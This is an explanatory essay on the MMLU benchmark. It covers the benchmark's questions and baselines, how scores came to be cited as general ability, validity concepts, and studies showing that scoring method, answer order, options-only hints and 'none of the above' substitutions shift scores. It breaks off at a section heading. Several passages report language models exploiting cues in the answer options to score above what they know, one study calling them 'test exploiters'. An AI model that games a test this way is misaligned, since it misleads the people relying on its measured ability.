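# The MMLU benchmark as a measure of general ability: what has to be true for a multiple-choice score to stand for broad capability

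## The MMLU benchmark and the two assumptions behind reading it as general ability

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. By 2024 the test had become the "de facto standard for evaluating LLMs" (large language models), according to *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), and companies, journalists and researchers often quoted the score as a measure of a model's general capability. Leading models soon scored so near the ceiling that the test barely separated them, a state called saturation.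 But inferring general capability from an exam score takes more than one step, and the reasoning is much the same for any benchmark of this type.

### Questions, subjects and baselines

One question from the high school statistics set goes roughly like this:

> A student's mark of 80 puts him at the 90th percentile of his class. The teacher then gives every student five extra points. At which percentile is he now?
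>
> (A) 80th  (B) 85th  (C) 90th  (D) 95th

The answer is C, because giving everyone the same bonus doesn't change the students' order. Other questions require a single fact, such as the number of chromosomes in a human body cell. Some require several steps. For example, a professional medicine question gives the blood results of a patient who bled heavily during thyroid surgery, and the test-taker has to work out which damaged vessel would explain the results.

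Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which applicants to US graduate schools take, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, as well as questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some fields appear at more than one level. High school psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, while professional psychology draws on practice material for the licensing exam for psychologists. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the subjects as areas "that are important for some people to learn", and did not derive the list from a theory of general ability. They remark that the number of subjects, 57, is also the number of Atari games in a well-known test of game-playing systems.

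The collection has a development set of five questions per subject, a validation set of 1,540 questions for tuning settings, and a test set of 14,079 questions for computing the score. These add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, but some have far more. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, count 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average over all questions gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry. They see no reason in advance why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence.

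MMLU has no large training set. Many earlier benchmarks came with a large set of example questions, and a model trained on them could pick up their quirks along with the skill. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that a model had already learned what it needed from text on the internet, much as people learn a subject mainly from books and conversation. They point out that fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions are available, while one legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes, so nobody could plausibly learn all of the law from practice tests.

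The model receives a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then up to five example questions with their answers, then the test question. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or zero-shot prompting if there are no examples. The model's answer is the option letter to which it assigns the highest probability.

Random guessing gives 25%, and in 2020 most models did little better. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored 43.9% with worked examples and about 37.7% without them. UnifiedQA, which its developers had trained on other question-answering datasets, did better, scoring 48.9% with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that such additional training helps, as well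 as size.

| Group | Number of subjects | Examples | GPT-3, largest (%) | UnifiedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | history, philosophy, law | 40.8 | 45.6 |
| Social sciences | 12 | economics, psychology, US foreign policy | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 19 | physics, algebra, computer science | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Other | 13 | medicine, accounting, nutrition | 48.8 | 54.6 |
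| All | 57 | | 43.9 | 48.9 |

The paper gives two human figures, a measured score and a rougher estimate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5% with no special training in the subjects. To estimate the expert figure of 89.8%, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they call "an educated guess". They then combined the results across subjects. So 89.8% is roughly the expected score of a committee with a very strong candidate for every exam, and no single person would come near it in all 57 subjects.

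### What the authors claimed

Hendrycks and colleagues began with evidence that high benchmark scores can overstate general ability, though others later inferred general ability from MMLU scores. The best models passed the human scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2018, within a year of its release. They reached human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about a year. Yet the same models were still well below people at understanding language as a whole, which suggested "a disconnect between our benchmarks and the actual capabilities of these models".

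To fix this, they made the new test broad and difficult. They designed it "to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining", the long phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. That aim is fairly narrow, but they also made broader claims. They wrote that a model with high accuracy "must possess extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", and that the test measures "real-world text understanding" because it mixes subjects and levels. They expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

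Much of their analysis, however, concerns how widely scores varied across subjects. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) and college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), which students normally learn first. It could complete the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, and the two differed by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues most consistently recommended using the benchmark to find such blind spots, and for that purpose the 57 separate scores matter more than their average.

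### How the claims grew

Benchmarks began partly as a way to avoid large claims. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) trace the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had spent years funding artificial intelligence research that made grand promises. In the late 1980s, the agency began funding work on concrete problems with public data instead, and judged systems on examples they had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers are again making claims about general capabilities, now based on benchmark scores.

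Sühr and colleagues document how the wording changed. The creators of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, described them as datasets or databases for assessing accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of measuring knowledge. Four years later, when Wang and colleagues introduced their harder version of MMLU, they named "expert-level intelligence" as the goal, meaning performance at least matching the top 10% of skilled adults on a diverse range of tasks. They then listed MMLU among the "popular benchmarks used to measure such general intelligence". Sühr and colleagues object that the creators of these older benchmarks had never claimed to measure general intelligence.

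The step is probably somewhat smaller than those two phrases suggest. The 2020 paper already claimed to test problem solving and text understanding as well as knowledge. Later in the same introduction, Wang and colleagues complain that MMLU's questions are mostly about knowledge and that models may reach the answers by shortcuts. They mention general intelligence only in passing, but passing remarks are quite good evidence of what people in a field take for granted.

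Companies made it familiar to read MMLU scores as a measure of general ability. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) called it "the most capable and general model we've ever built". The post cited results on 32 benchmarks, starting with MMLU, and described Gemini Ultra, which scored 90.0%, as "the first model to outperform human experts" on that test. Google's product page also showed the score beside 89.8%, labeled "Human expert (MMLU)". That figure is the 2020 paper's estimate, which included guesses, and Gemini Ultra beat it by 0.2 points.

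The following July, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) advertised that the small model scored 82.0% on MMLU, which it called "a textual intelligence and reasoning benchmark". A news report on the launch, VOV World's *OpenAI unveils cheaper small AI model GPT-4o mini*, said a higher MMLU score means a model can understand and use language better across many domains, "enhancing real-world usage". By then MMLU had become something like a unit of measurement. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saying that a version of the company's Llama model "is already around 82 MMLU".

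MMLU scores have also been used to compare countries. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index, has a section headed "The gap between Chinese and US models closes". The leading American models were ahead by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU at the end of 2023 and by 0.3 a year later. The gap also fell from 24.3 to 1.6 points on MATH (competition mathematics) and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval (programming), but only from 13.5 to 8.1 on MMMU, whose questions combine text and images. Someone looking only at MMLU would therefore conclude that the American lead had vanished, even though more than half of it remained on MMMU.

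Later reports of the finding mostly left out the qualification. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025*, a summary in charts, said that Chinese models had "rapidly closed the quality gap" and named MMLU and HumanEval, where the remaining differences were small. Scientific American illustrated the change with the MMLU numbers. The same Stanford chapter also used a 60% score on MMLU to measure the progress of small models. In 2022 the smallest model scoring above 60% had 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 a model with 3.8 billion did so. Yet the chapter lists MMLU among the saturated benchmarks, and on a saturated test a gap can close simply because the leading models have no room left to improve.

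### Construct validity and criterion validity

Psychologists and educators have long had to work out what exam scores mean, and their terms apply well to MMLU. A *construct* is an ability or trait, such as reasoning or intelligence, that nobody can observe directly and testers must infer from results. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures. *Criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts some outcome outside the test.

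The theory test for learner drivers shows the difference between construct and criterion validity. In many countries, learners must answer written questions about road signs, stopping distances and right of way before they may take the practical test. The construct is an understanding of the rules of the road. If most learners pass by drilling a published bank of questions until they recognise the right answers by sight, the test has poor construct validity, because the score mainly reflects memory of the bank. Establishing criterion validity would require following the learners afterwards to check, for example, whether high scorers pass the practical test more often or have fewer accidents in their first year.

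### The two assumptions

Reading an MMLU score as general ability requires two assumptions. The *measurement assumption* is that accuracy on the questions reflects the knowledge and reasoning they seem to require, which is a question of construct validity. The *transfer assumption* is that the ability measured carries over to tasks unlike the questions, so that the score predicts performance there. The evidence for this second assumption mostly concerns criterion validity. The pair is a way to analyze the inference, not a doctrine put forward by people who quote the score, though the sentence in the VOV World report comes close to asserting both.

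Either assumption can hold without the other. If MMLU measured recall of textbook facts perfectly, with no lucky guesses and no errors in the answer key, its scores might still not predict whether a model can draft a contract or find a fault in a program. GPT-3, for example, could reproduce the acronym for the order of operations but had trouble applying the order. A question about the acronym would have measured its recall correctly but predicted its arithmetic poorly.

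A test can also predict an outcome without measuring the ability it is meant to measure, which is less intuitive but at least as important. Careful people might study the question bank more thoroughly and also drive more cautiously, so theory scores would predict accidents even if the test measured only drilling. Sühr and colleagues raise a similar possibility for language models. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and the common cause may be the amount of computation used in pretraining, which depends on the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. If so, MMLU scores could predict performance on many other tasks by indicating how much computation a developer had used, whatever the questions were about.

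An MMLU score forecasts performance on other tasks only as long as the common cause behind both persists, which matters even to a purchaser who doesn't care why the forecast works. If a developer trains a small model heavily on exam-style material, its MMLU score can rise even if nothing else about it improves, and the old relation between the score and other tasks then no longer holds for that model. UnifiedQA's lead over the much larger GPT-3 was an early reason to take this seriously, because some of that lead may have come from practice at answering questions rather than from knowing more about the 57 subjects.

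### What evidence each assumption needs

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer the most useful framework for sorting the evidence. They adapt it from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, for whom validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test as such. On this view it makes little sense to ask whether MMLU is valid. The same score may be good evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another. In their notation,

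$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* is the set of benchmark results for some models *F*, *I* is the conclusion that someone wants to draw, and *A* is whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. Their procedure is to state the conclusion precisely, list the conditions, gather evidence for and against each of them, and then cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. They work through ImageNet and a sociological prediction contest rather than MMLU, but the conditions carry over without much difficulty.

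The most basic step, which they call generalization, goes from the questions in the test to other questions of the same kind. On the test set, a model's *empirical error* is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here *D<sub>e</sub>* is the set of test questions, *f(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the model's answer to question *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the answer in the key. For MMLU, *ℓ* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the formula gives the share of wrong answers, or one minus the accuracy. We want to know the *expected error*, the average over all the questions the test-makers might have drawn from the same source. The empirical error estimates this well if the test data are independent of the model, if the questions are independent random draws from one population, and if there are enough of them.

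MMLU does well on the last condition. With 14,079 random questions, a model whose true accuracy was 90% would score within about half a point of that 95 times out of 100. (Gemini's 0.2-point lead over the expert estimate is smaller than this margin, and the estimate itself may be inaccurate.) For a subject with only 100 questions and a model that gets half of them right, the margin is about ten points in either direction, so single-subject scores deserve more caution. It is harder to defend the condition that the questions were drawn at random. The students who collected them took what was free online, so the population is something like "practice exam questions on the web in 2020", which is much narrower than human knowledge. Independence fails if the questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination.

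Supporting the measurement assumption also requires connecting the benchmark to the ability itself, a step that Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualization and that depends more on argument than on statistics. The task has to capture the essentials of the ability, the questions have to cover its full range, and the scoring has to reflect what doing well means. These conditions are hard to meet in law, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that legal understanding includes giving answers "with stipulations and explanations", which nobody can do by choosing a letter. They settled on multiple choice for a sensible practical reason, since free-form writing is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric, but the test therefore leaves out part of legal understanding.

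Freiesleben and Zezulka add that to measure a hidden ability such as reasoning, researchers need a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, along with test data that sample the behaviour the theory connects to it. They then have to check the theory against the scores, which should agree with other measures of the same ability and diverge from measures of different ones. A test can fail by leaving out parts of the ability or by rewarding something unrelated to it. Agreement with other benchmarks is weaker support than it looks. Sühr and colleagues point out that if those benchmarks do not measure intelligence, a strong correlation with them counts against the new test.

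The transfer assumption needs a different kind of evidence because it extrapolates from one benchmark to others. Researchers can test it by running the same models on different tasks and comparing the results. If the assumption holds, scores should stay similar when the problems and the data change, and results under one scoring method should be informative about results under another. An argument about the content of the questions, however persuasive, cannot replace these comparisons. Good results also don't settle whether to deploy a model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that as a separate inference, which also depends on how useful the decision would be, whether it is fair to different groups, and what side effects it has.

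Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from the case of ImageNet that a claim about which model is better is much easier to support than a claim about how good any of them is. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. On other image collections, scores also dropped by large amounts while rankings remained stable. If the same holds for MMLU, it is far safer to say that a model scoring 85% will probably also beat a model scoring 70% elsewhere than to say what 85% amounts to in practice.

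Sühr and colleagues accept the ImageNet findings but doubt that they apply here. They argue that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. ImageNet models largely meet that condition, while language models from competing companies do not. Humans are furthest from meeting it, so on this account a model's lead over human experts on one exam is weak evidence of which would do better on a different task.

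## How multiple-choice scoring works and how much the format affects the score

A language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) comes next in a text. To score its answers, evaluators have to turn those probabilities into a choice among four options. They do this in several ways, which can give the same model quite different scores. The four options also let a model answer correctly by guessing, eliminating wrong options or using hints in the options. Experiments that change only the format give some idea of how much of a score comes from these strategies rather than from knowing the subject.

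### From probabilities to an answer

The original method picks whichever of the four letters has the highest probability and ignores everything else the model might have written. In a biology question from Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the most probable next token was "Zygote", which was not an option letter, but the model still got the point because the right letter was the most probable of the four.

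Evaluators can also let the model write a reply and check whether it is the right letter, so a reply such as "Zygote" scores zero. They often have to use this method because many companies don't release their models' probabilities. It is harder to use with chatbots, which reply in sentences. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that the first token of such a reply is an unreliable guide to the model's answer, and that answers taken from the written text are more consistent.

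A third method compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so evaluators add up logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{option}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here *w<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of the option and *T* is the option's length in tokens. Each extra token lowers the sum, so long options are at a disadvantage unless the evaluator divides by *T*. Unusual wording also lowers the sum, whether or not the option is true. Some versions show the model all four options first, while cloze scoring shows it the question with one option at a time. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) compares cloze scoring with the other methods.

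Hugging Face looked into all this because its public ranking showed much lower MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models than Meta's own paper did. It ran eight models through three evaluation programs, and these are six of them:

| Model | Letter probabilities (%) | Generated letter (%) | Full-text probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
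| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The two methods that score the answer's letter give nearly the same results. Scoring the full text of the answer lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and put Falcon-40B in first place, but it raised Falcon-7B from chance level to 35%. A weak model may well assign the right text a higher probability than the others without having learned to match a text with its letter. The programs' prompts also differed slightly (one left out the line naming the subject), but that probably explains little of the difference in scores. Alzahrani and colleagues later found that removing the subject line, or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly changed the ranking of eleven models.

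### Why published scores disagree

Developers choose their own prompts and scoring methods, so the scores they announce are not strictly comparable. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang used HELM, Stanford's open-source evaluation framework, to test 25 models on all 57 subjects under conditions as uniform as they could make them. Every model got the same five worked examples per subject and had to write the letter of its answer.

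HELM's MMLU scores for 25 models differed from the developers' reported scores by up to 5.0 percentage points. All eight proprietary models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored between 1.4 and 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported. Among the 17 models with downloadable weights, only Mistral 7B's score differed by more than two points. Claude 2.1 had the sixth-highest reported score, at 78.5%, but came eleventh on HELM with 73.5%.

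Some of the gap may come from prompts that suited the models badly, so it isn't enough to conclude that the companies inflated their numbers. Anthropic's interface rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2, so Mai and Liang had to rewrite it, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they told it to give a single letter. Outsiders often can't determine the cause because many developers publish too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, Google reported 71.8%, HELM reported 70.0%, and another group of researchers reported 65.2%.

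The best-known MMLU score, Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, depends on the method used. It came from "Chain-of-Thought with uncertainty routing", in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Mai and Liang point out that the same model scored 83.7% with the usual five examples. That is six points below the expert estimate, and also below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 under the usual method. Written reasoning is a legitimate way to use a model, since people sitting an exam are allowed to think, but the comparison with GPT-4 gave that advantage only to Gemini Ultra.

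### The guessing arithmetic

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets a quarter of its guesses right, so its accuracy *a* is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k = \frac{4a-1}{3}$$

GPT-3's score of 43.9% implies that it answered about 25% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 90% implies about 87%. For the online workers who scored 34.5%, the share is under 13%. Correcting for guessing turns a one-point difference in accuracy into one and a third points, so it lowers low scores much more than high ones and widens the gaps between models.

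Real models don't fit this picture, because they can have partial knowledge and misconceptions. A model that could rule out two options in every question, but never decide between the other two, would score 50%. The formula would credit it with knowing a third of the answers, when it actually had partial knowledge of all of them. Misconceptions lower the score. A model that falls for a common mistake does worse on that question than if it had guessed blindly, and good exam writers deliberately include common mistakes among the wrong options.

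Models also don't guess evenly among the letters. A model that knows half the answers and picks A for the rest scores 62.5%, as the formula predicts, if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Moving all the right answers to A raises its score to 100%, and moving them all to D lowers it to 50%. So a preference for one letter can have little effect on the overall average and still determine the answers to many individual questions.

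### Changing the order and the labels

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on MMLU and two other benchmarks, and moved every right answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% with all the right answers at A, and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, ranged from 60.9% (at D) to 74.2% (at C). LLaMA-30B trailed GPT-3.5 by 14 points in the original order but beat it when all the right answers were at A.

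The letters were a major cause of the imbalance. Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 1.0 points, while overall accuracy changed by no more than a point. For other models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, much of the imbalance remained without letters, so they must also have favoured certain positions in the list. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order didn't reduce its imbalance.

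Zheng and colleagues describe the probability that a model gives to a letter as a product of two parts, rescaled so that the four results add up to one:

$$P(\text{letter } i) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option shown at } i)$$

Suppose a model gives the letter A a weight of 0.35 and the letter B a weight of 0.27, regardless of which options they label. Based on content alone, it gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and the main rival 0.35. Each option's score is its probability multiplied by the weight of its letter. With the right option at A and the rival at B, the right option wins by 0.140 to 0.095. If the two trade places, the rival wins by 0.123 to 0.108. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.10 instead, the right option would win in either order.

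Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five benchmarks, including MMLU's abstract algebra, high school chemistry and professional law questions. According to a summary by Alzahrani and colleagues, certain orderings of the answer options raised or lowered GPT-4's accuracy on some MMLU subjects by up to 30%. These are extremes, and ordinary shuffling has a much smaller effect. But Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that shuffling the options lowered every tested model's score, though by different amounts.

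Changing the answer labels has a similar effect. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A to D with symbols such as $ and &, or with rare characters, and accuracy fell in all eleven models they tested. Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of benchmarks, that sensitivity to order and symbols is a sign that models learn superficial heuristics and miss the underlying structure of a problem.

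Later studies allow a milder interpretation. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put 41 open models through 12 benchmarks, including five MMLU subjects. They asked each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once at every letter, and counted a "flip" if the model did not stick to the same option throughout. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. If you took one question that flipped and one that did not, the flipping one would typically have the smaller gap 85% of the time. This is what the product formula would lead one to expect, and it suggests that order mostly decides questions on which the model was wavering anyway. (A student who is torn between two answers may also go with the first one on the page.)

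More accurate models flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the flip rate. Part of this correlation arises because accuracy limits the flip rate. A model that flips on a question gets at least one of its four presentations wrong, so the flip rate can't exceed 4(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy could flip on at most a fifth of the questions. But the correlation also holds where this limit has no effect.

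The effect has shrunk in newer models but has not gone away. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, used 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Questions that flip (%) | Imbalance between letters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 |

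The last column is nearly the same measure that gave 5.5 for GPT-3.5. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it is close to zero, even though the model changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. Ok and colleagues explain how this can happen. When the model's answer to a question is stable, it picks each letter exactly once over the four rotations, so only questions where the answer flips can make the letter totals uneven, and those flips can cancel out. They prove that the unevenness equals the flip rate multiplied by how one-sided the flips are. A developer can therefore remove the letter preference and report almost no bias while the model's answers still change.

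Some of these flips are the fault of the question, because rotating an option like "both A and B" changes what it means. Hanna and Feng counted 78 questions with an option of this kind, such as "all of the above", but that is under 7% of the questions, too few to account for most of the flips. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason in writing before answering cut its flip rate to about 13% and raised its accuracy to 89%. Llama-3.1-8B also became more accurate with reasoning, but it still flipped on more than half the questions. All four are small models, and the leading models of late 2026 probably flip less, if only because they make so few mistakes.

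### Options without the question

A blunter test is to hide the question and show the model only the four options. The model should then do no better than chance, unless the options contain clues to the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test in *Artifacts or Abduction*, using four open models on MMLU, the school science benchmark ARC and the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most frequent letter. The largest gain was 33 points, on HellaSwag, where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones.

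Balepur and colleagues first suspected contamination. To check, they kept the question but left the options blank or replaced all four with the right answer, so that only a model that had memorized the letter could score. No model did noticeably better than the baseline. They also had the models evaluate each option alone. On MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing the options. In some cases, the models could infer the missing question.

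Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how accurately a model could learn to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, the harder successor with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and text from a model may be easier to tell apart from text by an examiner.

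If a model correctly guesses 39% of the answers it doesn't know, instead of 25%, then by the guessing formula an accuracy of 43.9% implies that it knew only 8% of the answers, while an accuracy of 90% still implies that it knew 84%. Hints could therefore explain a good part of a low score but very little of a high one. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can see the question may not use the hints at all, so this is a rough worst case for a model of that skill.

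Newer models are better than older ones at picking the right answer when they see only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level benchmark. All of them scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first improved these options-only scores in 15 of 36 cases, compared with significant improvements in 25 when the models also saw the question.

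The researchers then examined the written reasoning and found both tricks and real knowledge. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without seeing the question, chose the engine because it was the only thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle and got it wrong. More often, though, models recalled facts about the options, threw out those that were false in themselves, or guessed the question and answered it. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real MMLU question 77% of the time, against 13% when it chose wrongly. It takes subject knowledge to reconstruct a question from its answers, so success without the question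 is weaker evidence against the measurement assumption than it first appears. (What a model writes is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer, although these texts passed several checks.)

### "None of the above"

If models get many of their correct answers through hints and elimination, they should do worse when the right option is missing. *None of the Others* (Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposes replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers", which makes that option correct. A model can then no longer recognise the answer by its association with the question. It has to reject every other option and choose "None of the other answers", even though that option is usually wrong in ordinary exams.

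Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to 100 medical exam questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none" was now right. All six models reasoned in writing before answering:

| Model | Original questions (%) | Right option replaced (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
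| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.7 | 38.2 |

The first two lost the least. They are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the others depend heavily on pattern matching. With only 68 questions, the individual figures are imprecise, but a drop of over 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

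It is less clear what the drop measures. Exam questions often ask for the best answer, so a test-taker trained on them learns to pick the least bad option even if none looks perfect. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models do the same. On MMLU and medical questions where the models' answers had been stable, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose "None of the above" more than 48.5% of the time when it was right. People may have some of the same trouble, since *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel patterns in humans and models.

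*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used a more balanced design and found smaller losses. Every question included "none" as an option, but it was right in only one of every *n* questions with *n* options, so a model gained nothing by always choosing or always avoiding it. When models worked out an answer before seeing these options, accuracy typically fell by 2 to 15 points. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when it chose "none", but it chose "none" in only 58% of the cases where it should have. In the rest it chose a wrong option, an error that ordinary MMLU questions can't expose because they always include the right answer.

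### Answering without options

Most people who use a chatbot do not supply four possible answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore gave models only the question and had a second model judge whether the reply matched the reference answer. To check this procedure, they hand-graded four leading models' replies to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. They kept only the questions that both human graders considered specific enough to have one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

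Scott's π measures agreement between grading methods, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The matching method uses a judge model to compare a free answer with the reference answer. On hard competition mathematics, where a program can check free answers exactly, matching with a very small judge agreed with the program at 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same model on the same problems agreed with the program at 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself. On GPQA Diamond, models scored over 20% lower without options.

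Raman and colleagues found even larger gaps with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, using the same guessing formula to measure the benefit. They treat a model's free-answer accuracy as what it knows, add the correct answers expected from guessing, and call any accuracy beyond that exploitation. For models above roughly 50 billion parameters, showing the options before the reasoning raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, far more than guessing could. Reasoning models picked the option closest to a slightly wrong result in only about 23% of the cases where they needed the options to answer correctly, so this was not the main reason for the gain. However, the program that graded free answers compared numbers and formulas strictly and may have rejected some correct replies, which would make the measured gap too large.

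The effect on MMLU itself is much smaller. Hanna and Feng had models write an answer without seeing the options, then used a language model to match it to one of the four. GPT-4.1 mini scored 81.6% this way, against 81.8% with the options in view. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.3 points, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.8. Because the matching step still forces a choice among four, a vague or slightly wrong answer can be matched to the right letter, which makes this test easier than one that grades the free answer directly. Still, the results suggest that these models did not need to see the options while reasoning. Consistent with this, Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free answers as long as the model finishes its reasoning before it sees the options.

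Different questions probably explain much of the difference between the studies. In mathematics, a model can substitute each option into the equation, which is far easier than solving it, but it can't check the name of a treaty this way. Many MMLU questions also make little sense without their options ("Which of the following…"), and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions in their benchmarks. The remaining questions were disproportionately scientific and technical, so the size of the effect in that study can't be applied directly to history or law.

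### Whether the ranking survives

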